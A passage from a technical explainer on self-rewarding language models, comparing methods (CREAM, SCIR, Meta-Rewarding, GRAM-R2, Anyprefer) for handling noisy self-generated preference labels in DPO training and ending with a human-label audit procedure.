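$$\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}\,0.7^{k}\,0.3^{5-k}\approx 0.84$$

Now suppose that the judge is always right on 70% of pairs and always wrong on the other 30%. A single run is as accurate as before, but adding votes leaves accuracy at 70%. Voting lowers accuracy on pairs that the judge usually gets wrong. If the judge is right 40% of the time on a pair, the majority of five verdicts is right only 32% of the time.

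At least one strong judge repeats nearly all of its mistakes from run to run. Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *GRAM-R2*, trained a judge with 8 billion parameters that writes out its reasons before each verdict. On RM-Bench, a single verdict per pair was right 85.7% of the time, and the majority of 16 verdicts was right 86.1% of the time. If the judge's errors had been independent across runs, the majority would have been right more than 99% of the time.

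Some judges prefer one answer to another but use scores too coarse to show it. In *IPO*, Garg, Singh and colleagues (2025) ask the judge whether each answer is acceptable and compare the probabilities it gives to the word "Yes". In one of their examples, a correct program for Fibonacci numbers gets 0.67, and a program that returns the wrong value for the second number gets 0.35. On RewardBench, this method raised the accuracy of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct to 77.7%, from 49.8% when it scored answers out of five. Much of the gain probably comes from breaking ties, since the judge often gave both answers the same score out of five.

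The prompt has to suit the task, however. When Garg and colleagues used prompts meant for other kinds of task, average accuracy fell to 58.4%, and accuracy on mathematics fell from 56.2% to 21.5%. Guessing would give about 50%, so the unsuitable prompts seem to have made the judge consistently prefer wrong solutions. A better prompt can correct that kind of error, but collecting more votes can't.

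### Weighting labels by agreement between rounds

Wang, He and colleagues (2024), in *CREAM*, treat a change in the model's ranking from one round to the next as a sign of unreliable labels. They reason that the order of two equally good answers will tend to flip as the model changes, while a clearly better answer will stay ahead. Each round has five steps:

1. The current model writes five answers to each prompt.
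2. It ranks them by their DPO scores, without a judging prompt.
3. The model from the previous round ranks the same answers in the same way.
4. The method finds the share of answer pairs that both models put in the same order, and averages it over all prompts. This is the agreement rate, $C$.
5. DPO trains the current model on the best and worst answers to each prompt, with weight $C$ on the label and weight $1-C$ on the reversed label.

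The loss is therefore

$$\mathcal L_{\text{CREAM}} = C\,\mathcal L(y_w,y_l) + (1-C)\,\mathcal L(y_l,y_w)$$

Five answers make ten pairs, so if the two models agree on eight pairs, $C$ is 0.8. By the same reasoning as for wrong labels, training on a pair settles at a margin of $\ln\frac{C}{1-C}$, which is 1.39 at 80% agreement and zero at 50%. CREAM adds the loss for the reversed label to prevent overconfidence in the model's labels, whereas the correction by Chowdhury and colleagues subtracts it.

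Wang and colleagues tested CREAM on Llama 2 and Llama 3 models of about 7 billion parameters. The table shows average accuracy on five tests of science, common sense and mathematics. The fixed-weight version uses the same loss, with a value of $C$ that the researchers picked by trying several. In the last row of each group, the labels come from an outside reward model and the tasks' correct answers.

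| Model and method | Before DPO | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, usual loop | 80.2% | 81.0% | 80.7% |
| Llama 3, fixed weight | 80.2% | 80.9% | 81.3% |
| Llama 3, CREAM | 80.2% | 81.7% | 83.4% |
| Llama 3, outside labels | 80.2% | 83.1% | 82.1% |
| Llama 2, usual loop | 49.4% | 48.0% | 40.1% |
| Llama 2, fixed weight | 49.4% | 48.2% | 50.0% |
| Llama 2, CREAM | 49.4% | 48.8% | 50.5% |
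| Llama 2, outside labels | 49.4% | 58.9% | 59.4% |

For Llama 2, CREAM prevented a large loss but gained only about one point over the starting model, while training on outside labels gained ten. The fixed weight gave nearly the same protection, so most of the benefit came from training less confidently, and measuring agreement added little. For Llama 3, measuring agreement added another two points.

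The paper presents CREAM as a way to learn less from doubtful pairs, but its algorithm averages agreement over all prompts and gives every pair in a round the same weight. At the start of training, this multiplies the gradient from every label, right or wrong, by $2C-1$, where $C$ is the average agreement. CREAM therefore can't weaken only the labels that favour long, padded answers.

Another of the paper's experiments fits this reading. Llama 2 averaged 50.2% after one round when Wang and colleagues used the outside signal only to calculate $C$, and 58.9% when they used it to supply the labels. A single number for the whole round evidently gives the model much less information than a better label for each pair.

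### Agreement can rise without accuracy

During Llama 3's training with CREAM, the agreement rate between successive models rose from 0.73 to 0.92, but the reported ranking accuracy was no higher than 70% on either the model's own answers or RewardBench.

Suppose, as a rough illustration, that both figures apply to the same pairs and that each of the two models is wrong on 30% of them. The models disagree on 8% of the pairs, and exactly one model is wrong on each of those. Both must then be wrong on (30 + 30 − 8) / 2 = 26% of the pairs. Comparing the current model's labels with the previous model's would therefore expose only about four of every 30 errors in the current model's labels.

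High agreement between rounds may only mean that the model has changed little. A model that training did not change would agree with its predecessor on every pair, even if its judgement was bad, and CREAM's loss deliberately limits how confident each update makes the model. Agreement is therefore better evidence of stability than of accuracy.

Two different signals from the same model might be less alike. The prompted judge and the DPO score disagreed on about half of all pairs in the experiment described earlier. *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* then proposes SCIR, a method that trains the two signals to agree and applies DPO only to pairs on which they already agree.

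How much such a filter helps depends on whether the signals are wrong on different pairs. If each is right on 70% of pairs and their errors are independent, they agree on 58% of pairs and are right on 84% of those. If they are always wrong on the same pairs, they agree on every pair but are still right on only 70%, so a higher agreement rate doesn't necessarily mean more accurate labels.

SCIR's training objective encourages agreement directly. Let $P$ be the DPO score's probabilities that the first or the second answer is better, and let $Q$ be the prompted judge's probabilities. The consistency loss is

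$$\mathcal L_{\text{con}} = \mathbb 1\{\max P>0.7\}\big[D_{\text{KL}}(Q\,\|\,P)+H(Q)\big] + \mathbb 1\{\max Q>0.7\}\big[D_{\text{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)+H(P)\big]$$

- $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are, and is zero when they are equal.
- $H$ is the entropy, which is highest when a signal is undecided. Without it, the two signals could satisfy the loss by both settling at 50%.
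- Each indicator switches on its half of the loss only when the signal that serves as the target is more than 70% sure. Training treats that target as fixed and moves the other signal towards it.

The first bracket simplifies to $-\sum Q\log P$. Minimising this loss pushes the judge towards complete certainty about whichever answer has the higher DPO score, rather than only making the two signals match. If $P$ gives the first answer 80%, the loss is 0.50 when $Q$ also gives it 80%, and falls to 0.22 when $Q$ gives it 100%. The formula contains no gold label, so the signals reinforce each other just as strongly when both wrongly reward padding as when both are right.

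SCIR nevertheless worked well in the paper's tests. Each round used 4,000 pairs of answers that the model had written, and the researchers reduced two known biases by averaging the judge's verdict over two prompts and both orders of the answers, and by penalising length. These are length-controlled win rates against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0:

| Method | Mistral-7B, start | Mistral-7B, round 3 | Mistral-7B-Instruct, start | Mistral-7B-Instruct, round 3 |
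|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted judge | 10.7% | 10.7% | 23.5% | 24.0% |
| DPO score as judge | 10.7% | 14.2% | – | – |
| Outside reward model | 10.2% | 15.9% | – | – |
| SCIR | 10.8% | 24.9% | 22.1% | 35.0% |

The gains were confined to general requests, and accuracy on grade-school mathematics hardly changed. The consistency loss accounts for only part of the gains. When the researchers removed it for the third round with Mistral-7B, the win rate still rose from 18.5% to 22.7%, compared with 24.9% for the full method. When they removed the agreement filter instead, the win rate was 22.4%.

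In a comparison run that used the usual loop with Mistral-7B-Instruct, labels on which the two signals agreed became less accurate with each round, as measured on RewardBench. Under SCIR, their accuracy rose. A developer who filters by agreement therefore needs to recheck the accuracy of the remaining labels after every round, preferably on the model's own answers, which the RewardBench test didn't use.

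### Training the judge

Filtering leaves a poor judge as poor as it was. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, the 2024 method that outlasted the usual loop's plateau, trains the judge on preferences between its own judgements:

1. The model scores each of its answers 11 times, with written reasons. For each prompt, the method picks the answer whose scores vary most.
2. The same model, in the role of a "meta-judge", compares every two judgements of that answer, in both orders, and decides which follows the scoring criteria better.
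3. A rating system like the one used for chess players turns these results into a ranking of the judgements.
4. The highest- and lowest-ranked judgements become a preference pair for DPO, unless the preferred one is too long.

The evidence that meta-training improved the judge is mixed. The researchers had each version of the model pick the best and worst answers from a fixed set, then checked whether GPT-4 ranked them the same way. After two rounds, GPT-4 agreed with the meta-trained judge on 61.6% of pairs and with the ordinary self-rewarding judge on 54.9%. After four rounds, the figures were 64.5% and 64.4%. Agreement with human rankings improved at first, but the improvement didn't last.

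The meta-judge also developed a bias towards higher scores. When two judgements gave different scores, it preferred the higher one 63% of the time in the first round and 98% in the second. The judge learned to score more generously, and its average score rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5, which left less room to tell good answers from better ones. The meta-judge also became more likely to prefer whichever judgement it read first. Adding another level of self-judgement can therefore pass that level's biases down to the judge, and nothing inside the loop identifies them as mistakes.

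*GRAM-R2* starts from much better data. Wang and colleagues trained a separate model on 40,500 human-annotated examples to explain why one answer is better, given the label. They used this model to write reasons for about a million existing preference labels and trained the judge on the result. They then ran three rounds of self-training, each with new unlabelled pairs.

In each of these rounds, the judge labelled 750,000 pairs. The researchers took a majority vote over several runs, dropped low-confidence labels, and used simple rules to remove explanations that were malformed or too long. They kept 500,000 pairs a round. The judge was less accurate when they kept only 300,000, presumably because it had less to learn from, and also when they kept 700,000, which let in more wrong labels.

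The finished judge reached 85.7% on RM-Bench, compared with 79.2% for a judge trained on the same million labels without explanations or self-training. A version trained without the million labels reached 82.6%, so the unlabelled data was useful, although this version also had some training on human labels. Accuracy was 80.4% without explanations, so they helped too.

These filters are better at catching errors the judge makes with low confidence than errors it makes with high confidence. If the judge prefers a padded answer with high confidence, the wrong label will pass both the vote and the confidence threshold. The explaining model won't flag the error, because its task is to justify the label it receives, and it can write a well-formed justification for a wrong one.

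### Information from outside the model

Tools can sometimes supply facts that a judge model lacks. *Anyprefer* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the judge a web search and a reward model when it evaluates text, and programs that detect or describe objects when it evaluates answers about images. As in the usual loop, the best and worst answers to a prompt become a pair. A further check rates the pair, and if the rating is too low, the system rewrites the prompts for both the judge and the model that writes the answers, then tries again.

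In a human check of 200 examples about images, the judge was right 89.6% of the time with tools and feedback and 67.2% without them. The researchers selected these examples by hand, so the gap may not hold for a random sample. The trained models improved less than the judge did. Their average score on language tests was 56.9 with the judge alone, 59.9 with tools and 61.0 with tools and feedback.

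This is no longer self-generated preference data in the strict sense, since the judge was GPT-4o and most of the models trained on its judgements had about 7 billion parameters. GPT-4o also did the further check on text, so it could easily miss mistakes it had made as judge. Tools are most likely to help when they supply information that neither model could have produced, such as the text of a web page or the result of running a program.

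Outside judges have biases too. In the *Meta-Rewarding* experiments, one round of training on labels from a 34-billion-parameter reward model lowered an 8-billion-parameter model's length-controlled win rate from 25.5% to 24.6%. Training on the model's own labels raised it to 27.9%. The researchers suspect that the reward model favoured long answers.

A slowly updated copy of the model is a cheaper reference. After every training step, this "teacher" moves a small part of the way towards the current model:

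$$\theta_{\text{teacher}} \leftarrow 0.99\,\theta_{\text{teacher}} + 0.01\,\theta_{\text{current}}$$

Newer models account for about 10% of the teacher after ten steps and 63% after a hundred. One bad update therefore has little immediate effect on the labels, unlike in the usual loop. Like the projection defence, though by a different method, this is a compromise between a frozen judge and one that changes freely. The teacher slows the spread of new errors, but it starts with the model's original errors, and any steady drift in the model eventually changes the teacher too.

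Developers can use tasks with checkable answers to correct the judge during training. The current model solves problems that have an answer key or a set of tests, the judge evaluates the solutions, and training rewards correct verdicts. The updated judge then labels open-ended answers as well. Because the solutions come from the current model, the correction adapts as the model's mistakes change. The method is useful only if better judgement carries over to other tasks, since a developer could label the checkable tasks directly with the answer key or tests.

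The results from Garg and colleagues give some reason for caution. The table shows judging accuracy on RewardBench for three general models.

| Judge | Chat | Code | Mathematics | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 78.3% | 83.1% | 56.2% | 93.2% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 61.3% | 70.9% | 96.2% | 83.9% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 59.6% | 73.9% | 55.0% | 87.9% |

A judge's accuracy on checkable tasks can't replace a measurement of its accuracy on other tasks. Mistral was by far the best of the three on mathematics but not on chat. Models with special training in mathematics also judged less accurately than general ones. These comparisons are between existing models, so training a judge on mathematics might still improve its judgement of prose.

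A small set of human labels can correct the judge on the task it will be used for. Wang and colleagues gave the *GRAM-R2* judge 1,000 labelled examples on science and engineering. It was then 17.1 percentage points more accurate than a judge trained on those examples alone, because it had already learned from a million others.

### An audit before and between rounds

Most of these remedies can look successful while the labels are still wrong, so a developer needs a check that doesn't depend on the model's own signals. The following procedure draws on the failures described so far:

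1. Draw prompts at random from those that the next round will use. Have the current model write, score and pair its answers exactly as it will in training.
2. Ask people to label these pairs without seeing the model's verdicts, in shuffled order, with ties allowed. For a personal assistant, the labels have to come from the users themselves. For checkable tasks, use the answer key.
3. Calculate accuracy overall, for each kind of task and for each group of users.
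4. For traits such as length, lists, flattery and confident tone, compare how often the judge and the people choose the answer that has more of the trait.
5. After the round, run the new judge on the old labelled pairs, and collect gold labels for a new sample of answers from the updated model.

If the judge agrees with a share $\hat p$ of $n$ gold labels, the 95% interval for its accuracy is approximately

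$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p\,(1-\hat p)}{n}}$$

Halving the width of the confidence interval for a measured accuracy takes four times as many labels. At 80% accuracy, 100 labels give a 95% confidence interval of ±7.8 percentage points, 400 give ±3.9 and 1,600 give ±2.0.

The same arithmetic applies to each group. If only 40 of 400 labels concern mathematics, the interval for mathematics is about ±12 points, which is enough to detect a judge that is guessing but not to tell 80% accuracy from 70%. If the minority in the earlier example, whose labels were right 30% of the time, made up 20% of the sample, it would supply 80 labels with an interval of ±10 points, and the problem would be obvious. For a group that makes up 2% of users, a random sample of 400 would contain only about eight labels, so the developer should sample such groups more heavily and weight them by their true share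 when calculating the overall figure.

Mistakes in the gold labels also affect the measured accuracy. If people mislabel 10% of pairs at random, a judge that is right 80% of the time will appear to be right 74% of the time. Having two people label part of the sample gives a rough idea of how common these mistakes are.

Detecting a decline between rounds takes more labels than measuring one round. With two separate samples of 400 labels, the interval for the change is about ±5.5 points, but a difference of only 4.2 points in fidelity separated a useful loop from a barely useful one. An 80% chance of detecting a fall of that size would require about 1,270 labels in each sample.

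Running the new judge on the old pairs detects smaller changes in the judge than testing it on a new sample, and it needs no new labels. Suppose the new judge reverses its verdict on 40 of 400 pairs, with 28 verdicts changing from right to wrong and 12 from wrong to right. Accuracy has fallen by four points, and chance alone would produce a split that uneven only about 2% of the time. The new sample is still necessary, because the updated model may write answers that are harder to judge.

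An overall figure of 80% can also conceal a shared error. In the following invented results, the judge agrees with people on 320 of 400 pairs:

| Answer the judge prefers | Pairs | Verdicts that match people's | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much longer than the other | 120 | 66 | 55% |
| Any other | 280 | 254 | 91% |
| All | 400 | 320 | 80% |

When this judge prefers a much longer answer, it is hardly more accurate than guessing. Discarding those 120 pairs would leave 280, which by Chowdhury and colleagues' formula are worth about 186 clean labels, compared with 144 for all 400. But a much longer answer would then never win in the training data, and the model could learn that short answers are always better. It would be safer to have people relabel every pair with a large difference in length, or to leave out all such pairs, whichever answer the judge preferred.

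A list of suspected traits will never be complete. Reading the wrong labels may reveal more traits, and 80 errors from a sample of 400 take an afternoon to read. The developer should decide in advance which results will stop the training, and keep the previous version of the model. Because the fidelity required depends on the model and the task, the first round is best run as a small trial, with people comparing the model's answers from before and after.
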